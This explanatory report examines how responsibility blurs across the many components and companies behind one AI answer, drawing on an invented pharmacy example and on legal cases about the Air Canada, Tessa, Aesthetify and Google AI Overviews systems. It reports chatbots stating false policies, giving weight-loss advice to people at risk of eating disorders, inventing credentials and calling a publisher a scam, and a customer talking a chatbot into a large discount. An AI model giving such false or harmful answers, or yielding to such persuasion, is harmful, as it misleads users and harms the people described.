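# Who is responsible for an AI answer produced by several models, tools and filters

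## How one AI answer is produced and how responsibility for it can blur

An answer from an AI product usually reaches the user under a single name, such as that of a pharmacy, airline or search engine. Several pieces of software, which may belong to different companies, normally help produce it. The response stack is all the components that produce one answer, from the interface to the AI model and back. The company whose product shows the answer is the operator. If a different company makes the underlying model, that company is the model supplier. When an answer is false or does harm, these parties often disagree about which component went wrong and who is responsible.

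People were building products out of other people's parts before chatbots existed. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of a thermostat that runs on data from a national weather service, which takes readings from other parties' thermometers. A response stack is a chain of this kind that runs in a few seconds, and the user sees little more than its last step.

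### One question, six components

In an invented example, a pharmacy has a chat assistant in its app, and a parent asks it how much paracetamol syrup they can give their four-year-old. The pharmacy sells the syrup in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other. The parent has the stronger bottle at home but doesn't mention it because the app doesn't prompt for the strength.

The message starts in the app, which is the interface. Whoever designed the app chose whether to send anything else with the typed words, such as the customer's purchase history, which here would reveal the bottle. The pharmacy may run the app itself or pay a software firm to run it. The parent sees the app, with the pharmacy's logo at the top.

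Next the app attaches a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the user normally does not see. The pharmacy, or the firm that built the app, has written that answers should be short, cover only products in stock, and mention the pharmacist for anything serious. The instruction to keep answers short makes the model less likely to give the one useful reply, which is to ask the parent which bottle is in the cupboard.

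A router then picks a model to handle the message. A brief question looks easy, so it goes to a small, cheap model rather than a slower, more thorough one. The model supplier, a cloud platform or the app's builder may control this choice. The parent doesn't see it happen, but may notice that the reply is quick.

Before the model writes, a retrieval component fetches documents for it to use. Here, it searches medicine leaflets that a drug-information company licenses to the pharmacy and returns the one for the weaker syrup, the closest match for a four-year-old. The app may show a link to the leaflet, though many apps don't.

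The model receives the instructions, the question and the leaflet, and produces two sentences that include the leaflet's dose in millilitres for that age. The model supplier trained it and may run it on computers rented from another company. The parent reads the words but probably never learns the model's name.

The last step is a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and can block, flag or redirect them. It scores the draft for danger. The amount is ordinary for a four-year-old on the weaker syrup, so the score stays under the threshold and the answer passes. One company may have built the classifier while another set the threshold. When an answer passes, nothing on the screen shows that a filter checked it.

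The answer appears under the pharmacy's logo, and a parent who follows it gives the child double the intended dose. No component broke down. The leaflet was accurate, the model copied the figure correctly, and the quantity was within the filter's normal range. The mistake arose because no component checked that the leaflet matched the bottle.

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) calls the points where a learned model meets fixed rules "governance seams" and illustrates them with a fraud check. A model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The rule sends payments to review at 0.75, so the payment goes through, and it later proves fraudulent. An investigator then has to ask whether the score was wrong, whether the threshold was wrong for that type of payment, or whether the records fail to show how the two combined. Different subsystems may log the model's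 score and the rule's result in different formats and keep them for different lengths of time.

The number of companies behind a stack varies a good deal. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in AI supply chains into six roles: infrastructure, data, models, intermediary services, user-facing products, and the users themselves. One large firm can fill several of these at once. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a chain may also differ each time it runs, and that its full structure may only become apparent once it has produced its result. If the parent rewords the question tomorrow, a different model may answer from a different leaflet. Anyone who wants to know what happened the first time needs a record of that run.

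### The arithmetic of small faults

Now suppose the components do fail occasionally, each of them on 1% of questions. The answer is sound only if all six work. If they fail independently of one another, the share of sound answers is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941,

or about 94%. Over 10,000 questions, each supplier finds about 100 faults in its own component and can truthfully report a fault rate of 1%. The users meet about 585 bad answers, nearly 6%, or one in seventeen.

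The calculation assumes that any single fault is enough to spoil the answer and that faults are independent, meaning that a fault in one component makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. Without independence, the share of bad answers could be anywhere from 1%, if all six components fail on the same questions, to 6%, if no two ever fail on the same question. Independence gives a result close to the top of that range. The range applies as long as each component has a 1% fault rate inside the working stack.

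The 1% itself is the weaker point. A supplier typically measures it on the component alone, with inputs the supplier chooses, but in the stack the inputs come from somebody else's component. Suppose retrieval returns a correct but ambiguous document 5% of the time, which nobody counts as a retrieval fault, and the model errs on 20% of those. The model's error rate in the stack is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, almost twice what its supplier measured. With the other five components unchanged, the user's share of bad answers rises to about 6.8%. Cobbe and colleagues make the general point that statistical guarantees may not survive when someone joins systems, and that the makers of the parts may have evaluated them against different threats.

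Dependence between components does most harm when one is meant to catch another's errors. If a model errs on 1% of questions and a filter misses one error in ten, wrong answers get through on 0.1% of questions, provided the filter's misses are unrelated to whatever misled the model. If both learned from the same flawed data, the filter may miss most of the model's errors. Engineers in older industries call this common-mode failure. As Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had at least two of every safety system. In March 1979 a relief valve jammed open, and the backup water could not flow because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed it.

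Makers who each tested only their own component would find none of this. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) calls for audits that cross company boundaries and examine both the components and the relations between them. Such audits would be difficult for firms that keep their systems confidential from one another.

### Four senses of "responsible"

After the overdose, the question "who is responsible?" could be asking about four different things.

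Asking who is responsible may mean asking who caused the outcome. Here that includes the firm that designed an app with no question about the bottle, the person who wrote the instruction to be brief, the company whose leaflet was retrieved, the maker of the model, and the parent who measured out the syrup. Whether someone helped cause the outcome is a matter of fact, and having done so does not by itself put them at fault.

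Asking who is responsible may mean asking who deserves blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) sets out a common philosophical test: a person deserves blame only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently. This test clears the leaflet company if it never knew how the app would use its text, but it does not clear a pharmacy manager who knew about the two strengths and launched the assistant without trying the obvious question.

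Legal liability, meaning who must pay damages or face a penalty, is also a separate matter, because the law can hold a party liable even if it did nothing blameworthy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Europe's revised Product Liability Directive extends liability without fault to the makers of defective components and software.

Finally, someone may owe the parent an explanation or a remedy. Hopkins and colleagues divide remedies into recourse, which stops the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which keeps it from happening. Different companies may have to provide these. The pharmacy can warn its customers the same night and refund them, but if the search index mixes up the two leaflets, only the firm that runs the index can fix it.

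Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide responsibility differently, separating gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to look ahead and prevent harm. For disputes over AI answers, this report's cruder fourfold division is mostly enough, and it prevents a common confusion. A company that says "our model worked as designed" has made a claim about cause, or perhaps about blame, but has not settled whether it owes the user an explanation.

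### Onlookers, contributors and scapegoats

Responsibility can blur even when everyone uses the word in the same sense. Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of responsibility when many parties contribute to one outcome. The classic evidence for it comes from a psychology experiment that used an intercom.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University, 59 of them women. Each sat alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, expecting to discuss personal problems at college with other students. The other voices were recordings. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, growing incoherent and begging for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the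 student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Many of those who stayed silent had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still torn over what to do, and that believing others were present had made it easier to do nothing.

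More listeners also means more people who might help, which can cancel out the drop in each listener's chance of helping. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the rates in the table, this formula gives the victim about an 85% chance of help by the end of the fit, whether there are one, two or five listeners. But help came later with five listeners than with one. At 45 seconds, the chance was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

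It is unclear how far this applies to companies. The groups were small, and the students were bystanders who had not caused the emergency, whereas every firm in a response stack has contributed something and usually has a contract. The experiment applies most directly to an employee who notices a problem. If an engineer at the drug-information company sees two strengths of syrup under one heading and assumes that the app's builder must have tested for it, the engineer is in much the same position as the student with the headphones.

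The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it becomes hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that the difficulty shrinks if the outcome is described narrowly. Nobody may be answerable for an oil spill as a whole, but somebody may be answerable for skipping a safety precaution at the well. Similarly, in the pharmacy example, it is easier to find who was responsible for the index not recording the strength than who was responsible for the child having too much.

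What Matthias calls a responsibility gap can arise even when only one company is involved. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that its maker could not predict and its operator cannot control, so under the control test neither deserves blame. In his example, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss a meeting. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might still be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This matters for chatbots because an operator may know that some answers will be wrong even if it cannot foresee which ones.

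In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on the wrong person. Elish takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, and the system keeps its good reputation. Headlines blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error, although the operators had relied on misleading instruments. In the pharmacy's case, the person most likely to be blamed this way is the pharmacist on duty, whom the app names as the person to ask but who never saw the conversation. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a therapist in a similar position, who must step in whenever one of many parallel chatbots raises an alarm and is held responsible despite having little power to prevent harm.

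These accounts describe two problems that need different remedies. People inside the stack may do less because they know others are involved, and people outside it, such as the parent, a journalist or a judge, may be unable to tell whom to hold to account. Thompson identifies both, noting that those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see it and that others are less likely to hold them to it. Either problem can occur alone. Even if six suppliers are all conscientious, the parent may still not know which of them is responsible. A single company with its name on everything can also have teams that each wait for another to act. For the first problem, Thompson proposes designating particular people in advance to oversee the whole structure and answer for its defects. That does little for outsiders who don't know the structure exists. They need disclosure, records and a way to locate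 the fault afterwards.

### Research on AI supply chains

Studies of how companies build AI systems give some evidence that both problems are real. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to treat their own module as the limit of their responsibility and to place the harm further up or down the chain. One engineer, who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts, disclaimed full responsibility for the underlying framework. He expected the next engineer to know about biased output and put the final responsibility on the client who would deploy the service. Another compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels.

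Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without understanding the inside of the others. Modularity makes large systems possible to build, but it also makes ignorance of the neighbouring part look like good workmanship. Some engineers did look beyond their own part. One team that disliked a client's plan to track garment workers on video let the project slide until the client gave up, and several engineers worried about their own or their employer's reputation. The interviews predate ChatGPT. They record what engineers said about their duties, so they cannot show how often this way of working leaves a fault unreported.

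Some of the ignorance is unintentional. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", meaning that a company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, perhaps the firms those deal with, and little beyond. The model supplier doesn't know that a pharmacy sells two strengths of syrup, and the pharmacy can't inspect the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company at the end of the chain may not know about risks that arose earlier: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise it has created a risk; and some risks arise only from the combination of parts, so they appear only in use. The wrong dose arose from such a combination.

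Contracts can widen the gap between control and accountability. Cobbe and colleagues observe that large AI providers reserve the right to change or withdraw their services at will while disclaiming legal responsibility for what results from their use. A small customer can only accept those terms or go without the service.

An outsider would struggle to map the chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for documents about 36 major model developers and, from more than 13,000 documents, extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. A regulator could use this map to find the firms on which many others depend. But it leaves out private deals, and it shows which companies do business together, not whose components handled a particular parent's question.

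There is less agreement on what to do. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want each layer to be accountable for its own contribution, with documentation, certification and contracts carrying assurance from one layer to the next. This would work well for a leaflet with a misprint or a filter that crashed, but badly for the syrup, where every layer could have a clean certificate. Making the operator answer for everything would instead hold one company responsible for layers it cannot control. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not by itself make it responsible for such layers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a middle course, in which the company that puts the system to use stays primarily responsible and the others answer in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that measure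 the pharmacy is primarily responsible, since it stocked both bottles and could have had the app ask which one the parent was holding.

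## Air Canada and an eating-disorder charity: chatbots run for an organisation by a vendor

In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for a wrong answer from its website chatbot. The tribunal is an online small-claims body that handles claims of up to CA$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Nobody had told the tribunal who built the chatbot or how it worked. Lawyers and AI researchers were still discussing the ruling in 2026.

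### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in their immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, under which customers could not claim the fare after they had completed their travel.

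Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and a representative said the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the two discussed applying afterwards. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and sent in the form on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still paid no refund, though it says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and went to a tribunal. But *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that the fault affected every customer who asked the chatbot the same thing.

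Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things on the balance of probabilities:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Rivers found one in the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page.
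3. The defendant made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

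The third finding has the least support. Rivers did not identify any check that the airline had skipped or warning that it had ignored, and he could hardly have done so, because Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of the chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) criticises the decision for explaining so little about why the airline was negligent. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it is not even clear whether the chatbot used AI. An operator that does not explain what care it took seems likely to lose on this element.

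Moffatt had claimed $880. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02. (The decision contains two slips in addition, of $10 each, both against Moffatt. Rivers's own method gives damages of $670.88.)

### Air Canada's defences

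Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is the best known in the case, and later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Rivers answered that a chatbot is still just part of the website, and that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

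The bereavement page, like the pharmacy's leaflet in the earlier example, was accurate, and the airline's other main argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule there. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the case as an insurance loss, describes the same fault in engineering terms: a correct policy source existed, but nothing constrained the chatbot's output to match it.

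In Air Canada's favour, the reply included the link, and a customer about to spend some $1,600 might reasonably open it. But nothing in the reply suggested that the page would contradict it, and people don't usually follow a link to check whether the sentence around it is false.

Relying on a chatbot can be unreasonable in other circumstances. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a 2026 social media post about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. That customer would struggle to claim innocent reliance, whereas Moffatt had only asked a question. Hinojosa would decide such cases by apparent authority, a rule of agency law that binds a business to what it led a reasonable customer to believe its agent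 could do. Customers would not need to prove that the business had been careless, which would avoid the weakest step in *Moffatt*.

The decision applies only to the dispute between Moffatt and the airline and does not bind other courts, as a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons noted. Air Canada said that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, protected it, but it never produced the relevant part, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could excuse a chatbot's error. If Air Canada used a vendor, meaning an outside company that builds or runs a chatbot for the operator, the decision does not name it, and no vendor took part in the case. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the airline could recover from someone else the money it had to pay Moffatt.

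### Tessa

The dispute over Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), centred on the vendor. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) sets out the parties' accounts. NEDA funded a team of researchers to build a program that would help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team, says they knew AI was not ready for these patients, so the version they tested could only choose among prewritten replies. The vendor, a mental health chatbot company called Cass, ran Tessa as a free service. NEDA was the operator because it offered Tessa to the public as its own resource.

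In 2022 Cass made what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, calls a "systems upgrade". It included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could produce sentences that no clinician had written. The researchers' tests of the scripted version did not cover these new replies.

In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and begin to "pivot" to the chatbot Tessa. The news became public in late May. Sharon Maxwell, an eating-disorder consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and got advice to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. As Maxwell said, this might sound harmless to most people, but a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder. A general-purpose safety filter could easily have let this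 advice through, as the pharmacy's filter did with the syrup dose.

NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's account, then deleted its statement after evidence supported her, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, blamed Cass, saying that it had never told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. Rauws said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both could be right, because a contract may allow upgrades in general terms without anyone at the customer learning what a particular upgrade does. Such terms are common. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that all six let the provider change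 the service without notice.

The parties also disagreed about earlier complaints. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder association, reported that Tessa had advised her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. Rauws said this was prewritten text, not generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA had reported a problem with an answer from the generative feature, and that Cass had dealt with it at once. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen a faulty generated answer months before Maxwell did, which makes NEDA's claim of ignorance much weaker. A log of which component produced each reply could have settled both points.

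Both organisations apologised. NEDA took most of the public criticism and lost the chatbot just as it was closing its helpline, leaving people looking for help with neither. Gizmodo reports 2,500 users and cites Maxwell's point that outsiders cannot tell how many of them received harmful advice. Ostroff said that for someone with an eating disorder it made no difference whether the advice was scripted or generated.

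### What vendor contracts usually provide

A good contract could have settled much of this in advance, for instance by requiring Cass to get written approval before adding a generative feature. Contracts for AI products tend to favour the vendor. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compared a sample of AI contracts with ordinary online software agreements, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts.

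| Share of contracts in which ... | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| the vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| the customer's liability has a cap | 38% | 44% |
| the vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| the vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack gives no sample size for the AI contracts, so these figures are a rough guide. All kinds of software vendors cap their liability. The larger difference between AI vendors and the others is in what they will promise about the product, and an operator can complain of a breach only if the vendor has made such a promise.

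The cap is often low. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, drawing on a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, reports that most agreements limit the vendor's total liability to twelve months of fees. Suppose an airline pays a chatbot vendor $100,000 a year on those terms, and 1,000 customers each lose $650.88, as Moffatt did. The airline owes them $650,880. Even if the vendor accepts all the blame, the airline recovers at most $100,000 and bears the remaining $550,880, about 85% of the total.

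An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. In Mack's sample, 33% of AI vendors indemnified customers against claims that the product infringed someone's intellectual property, which would not cover a claim from a passenger misled about a fare. Vendors also attach conditions. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, among them the general terms of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's indemnity for business customers excludes anyone who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. An operator that turns off a filter to make its chatbot less restrictive may therefore lose its indemnity. Some indemnities protect the vendor instead. Cursor, a coding tool, requires users to defend its maker against claims arising from their unauthorised use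 or legal violations. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.

Besides having the bargaining power to impose these terms, vendors want to pass on risks they cannot insure. Honigman notes that technology companies' professional insurance often excludes losses from invented answers, and that a body that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 liability policies. The operator may have no cover for these losses either, and the vendor's indemnity may not be backed by insurance. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* reports that customers willing to pay enterprise prices can get higher caps. A charity using a free service has little to bargain with.

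### Dividing the work as well as the money

Contracts of this kind mostly settle who pays. Shared-responsibility frameworks, which the AI industry has borrowed from cloud computing, are meant to assign tasks to each party. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern computer systems, published a version that compares the model supplier to a car manufacturer, the company that builds a product on the model to a dealer or rental firm, and the user to a driver. The company must follow the supplier's conditions and pass them on to the user in plain language.

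CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, has a more detailed scheme. CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix* describes it as dividing a system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and naming one accountable owner for each responsibility. The information layer would cover the accuracy of Air Canada's fare policy, and the application layer would cover making the chatbot's replies agree with it. For Tessa, Cass would have owned the new feature, but NEDA, at the business layer, would have owned the decision to let generative AI talk to people at risk of eating disorders. If Cass had told NEDA about the upgrade, working through the layers beforehand would have exposed the disagreement.

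The frameworks are voluntary, and a court need not adopt their division of responsibilities. ISACA expects the end user to check that outputs are accurate. That is sensible advice for an office worker using a chatbot to draft a report, but applied to Moffatt, it would require the double-checking that Rivers said Air Canada had no good reason to expect.

### Why the vendor contract does not bind the user

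A contract ordinarily binds only the parties who agreed to it. Moffatt had no contract with any chatbot vendor, and the claim rested on a duty that Air Canada owed its customers directly. In the example of the 1,000 passengers, the vendor's cap limits only what the airline can claim back from the vendor, and the airline still owes the passengers the full amount.

An operator can limit what it owes its users only through terms that they have accepted and that a court is willing to enforce. Air Canada's tariff might have tested this. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services they studied disclaimed any assurance of accuracy while making users responsible for outputs. They argue that such terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, because users lack the information and control they need to fulfil these duties. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of five model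 providers, likewise concludes that companies are quietly shifting accountability onto users.

A German court has now ruled in a case where the operator of a chatbot blamed its vendor. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments whose two managing directors are doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on Aesthetify's website answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither holds. In response to further questions, it produced two more specialist titles, which do not exist.

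Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these had caused the answers. It said another firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own web texts, which it said were accurate. It also argued that visitors know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles anyway.

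On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these defences. It held that a company's conduct includes what it does through software, relying on an earlier German ruling about a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. The court found that Aesthetify, which ran the chatbot on its website, had decisive influence over how it communicated, because it had the chatbot changed without difficulty after the complaint. The changes were an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and a filter to suppress that word in replies. The court attributed the decision to use the chatbot in its particular form to Aesthetify and the IT firm working on its behalf, so hiring Curia did not reduce Aesthetify's responsibility for the answers, and no one had to trace the fault to a component.

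The court ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 in warning costs and to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The two rulings rest on different law. Moffatt had to prove carelessness and a loss, while the German association sought an order under unfair-competition law and had to prove neither. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) still describes a possible trend towards making companies in effect strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers, and warns that blaming a vendor may not work as a defence. It found no similar decision in the United States, although a 2025 California statute already bars defendants from arguing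 that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

The Hamm court's reasoning depends on control, so an operator may have some argument against liability if its vendor changes the chatbot without telling it, as NEDA says Cass did. Haerting's *A chatbot gone astray* reads the judgment as applying as long as the company using the AI can sufficiently influence how it operates. NEDA may not have been able to rewrite Tessa's replies, but it had the chatbot offline within a day of seeing the screenshots.

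## Google's AI Overviews in court: whose statement is it?

Google runs both its search engine and the AI model that writes AI Overviews, the summaries shown above the ordinary search results. Unlike NEDA and Aesthetify, it therefore cannot blame an outside firm that built the system, and in court it pointed to the websites that the overviews summarise. In 2026, two German regional courts considered whether an overview is Google's own statement or only another way of showing what other people have published. On 28 May, a court in Munich held that it was Google's own statement. Four days later, in a dispute about perfume, a court in Berlin held that Google did not present such texts as its own content.

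### Protection for other people's content

Intermediary protection means the legal rules that shield a service from liability for content that others supply. In the EU, these rules are now in the Digital Services Act. A host, such as a site that stores users' posts, is not liable for a post until it knows the post is illegal, and it stays protected if it then removes the post promptly. A court may still order the host to end a violation, as the Munich court noted in LG München I (2026).

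In Germany, someone whose rights are under attack can also get a court order against a *Störer*, or "interferer", without proving that the interferer was careless. A direct interferer causes the violation, while an indirect interferer contributes to someone else's. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a search engine that merely makes pages findable as an indirect interferer, which has to act only when a specific complaint alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that a search engine usually cannot investigate what pages say because it has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. They also thought that a general duty to check everything would threaten search engines, without which people could not make sensible use of the internet.

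The same court had ruled in 2013 that Google is in principle responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, which propose ways to finish a search, because its own program produces them. But Google normally has to act only once it learns of a possible violation.

Google relied on both rulings in Munich. If an overview is a display of other people's pages, Google has to act only when it receives a complaint that shows an obvious violation. That limit does not apply if the overview is Google's own content.

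### The searches for a "scam"

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the name of their online shop and *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. It also listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, quotes some of the overview's advice to readers, such as to be extremely cautious and to refuse to pay unjustified demands.

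A search on 26 January returned a similar text, with the added claim that the shop billed people for services after phone calls that never took place.

Google did not dispute that its autocomplete offered the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") when somebody typed in the company's name. Autocomplete could therefore lead a person who did not have a scam in mind to the question that the AI Overview answered with "Yes".

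On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the search still returned much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed, and the new ones included advice not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. After a hearing on 23 April, the court issued an interim injunction on 28 May, almost four months after the first complaint. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, and the court can also order detention for its managers.

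### Why the Munich court called the text Google's own

The court first observed, in paragraph 34 of the judgment, that the overviews summarised and evaluated the search results in their own words and under their own headings. The opening "Yes" affirmed the searcher's suspicion, which a list of links does not do. No linked page had the same sequence of summary, warning signs and recommended steps. Google was responsible for what the AI produced because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence it and its algorithms.

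The court gave most weight to the point that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages (paragraph 35). None of those pages connected the publishers with the other companies or said that they kept changing names. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

A retrieval component in the response stack seems to have fetched a page about the wrong company, and the model then wrote as though it were about the right one. The pharmacy's chatbot made a similar mistake with the leaflet for the weaker syrup. The judges did not ask which component had failed. Google controlled every component, so it would have had to stop the statements whichever one was at fault.

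In paragraph 39, the court addressed the argument that a search engine cannot investigate the whole web. It agreed that Google could not easily check whether a stranger's website was truthful, but found that Google could compare its own text with the pages it was based on, by automated means if necessary, without contacting their authors. The court also rejected the idea that people need overviews in the way they need search engines, since links already let them navigate the mass of information online and an overview is an additional convenience.

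Google argued that the links showed readers the sources, and that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly. In paragraph 43 the court replied that the overviews went beyond the linked pages, so the links could not show that all of the content came from somebody else. It accepted that readers might be able to disprove a false statement by checking, but this does not normally free whoever made it from liability. German press law applies the same rule to a headline that makes sense by itself, since many people read only the front page. The overviews also made sense by themselves, and nothing in them indicated that they might be unreliable. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

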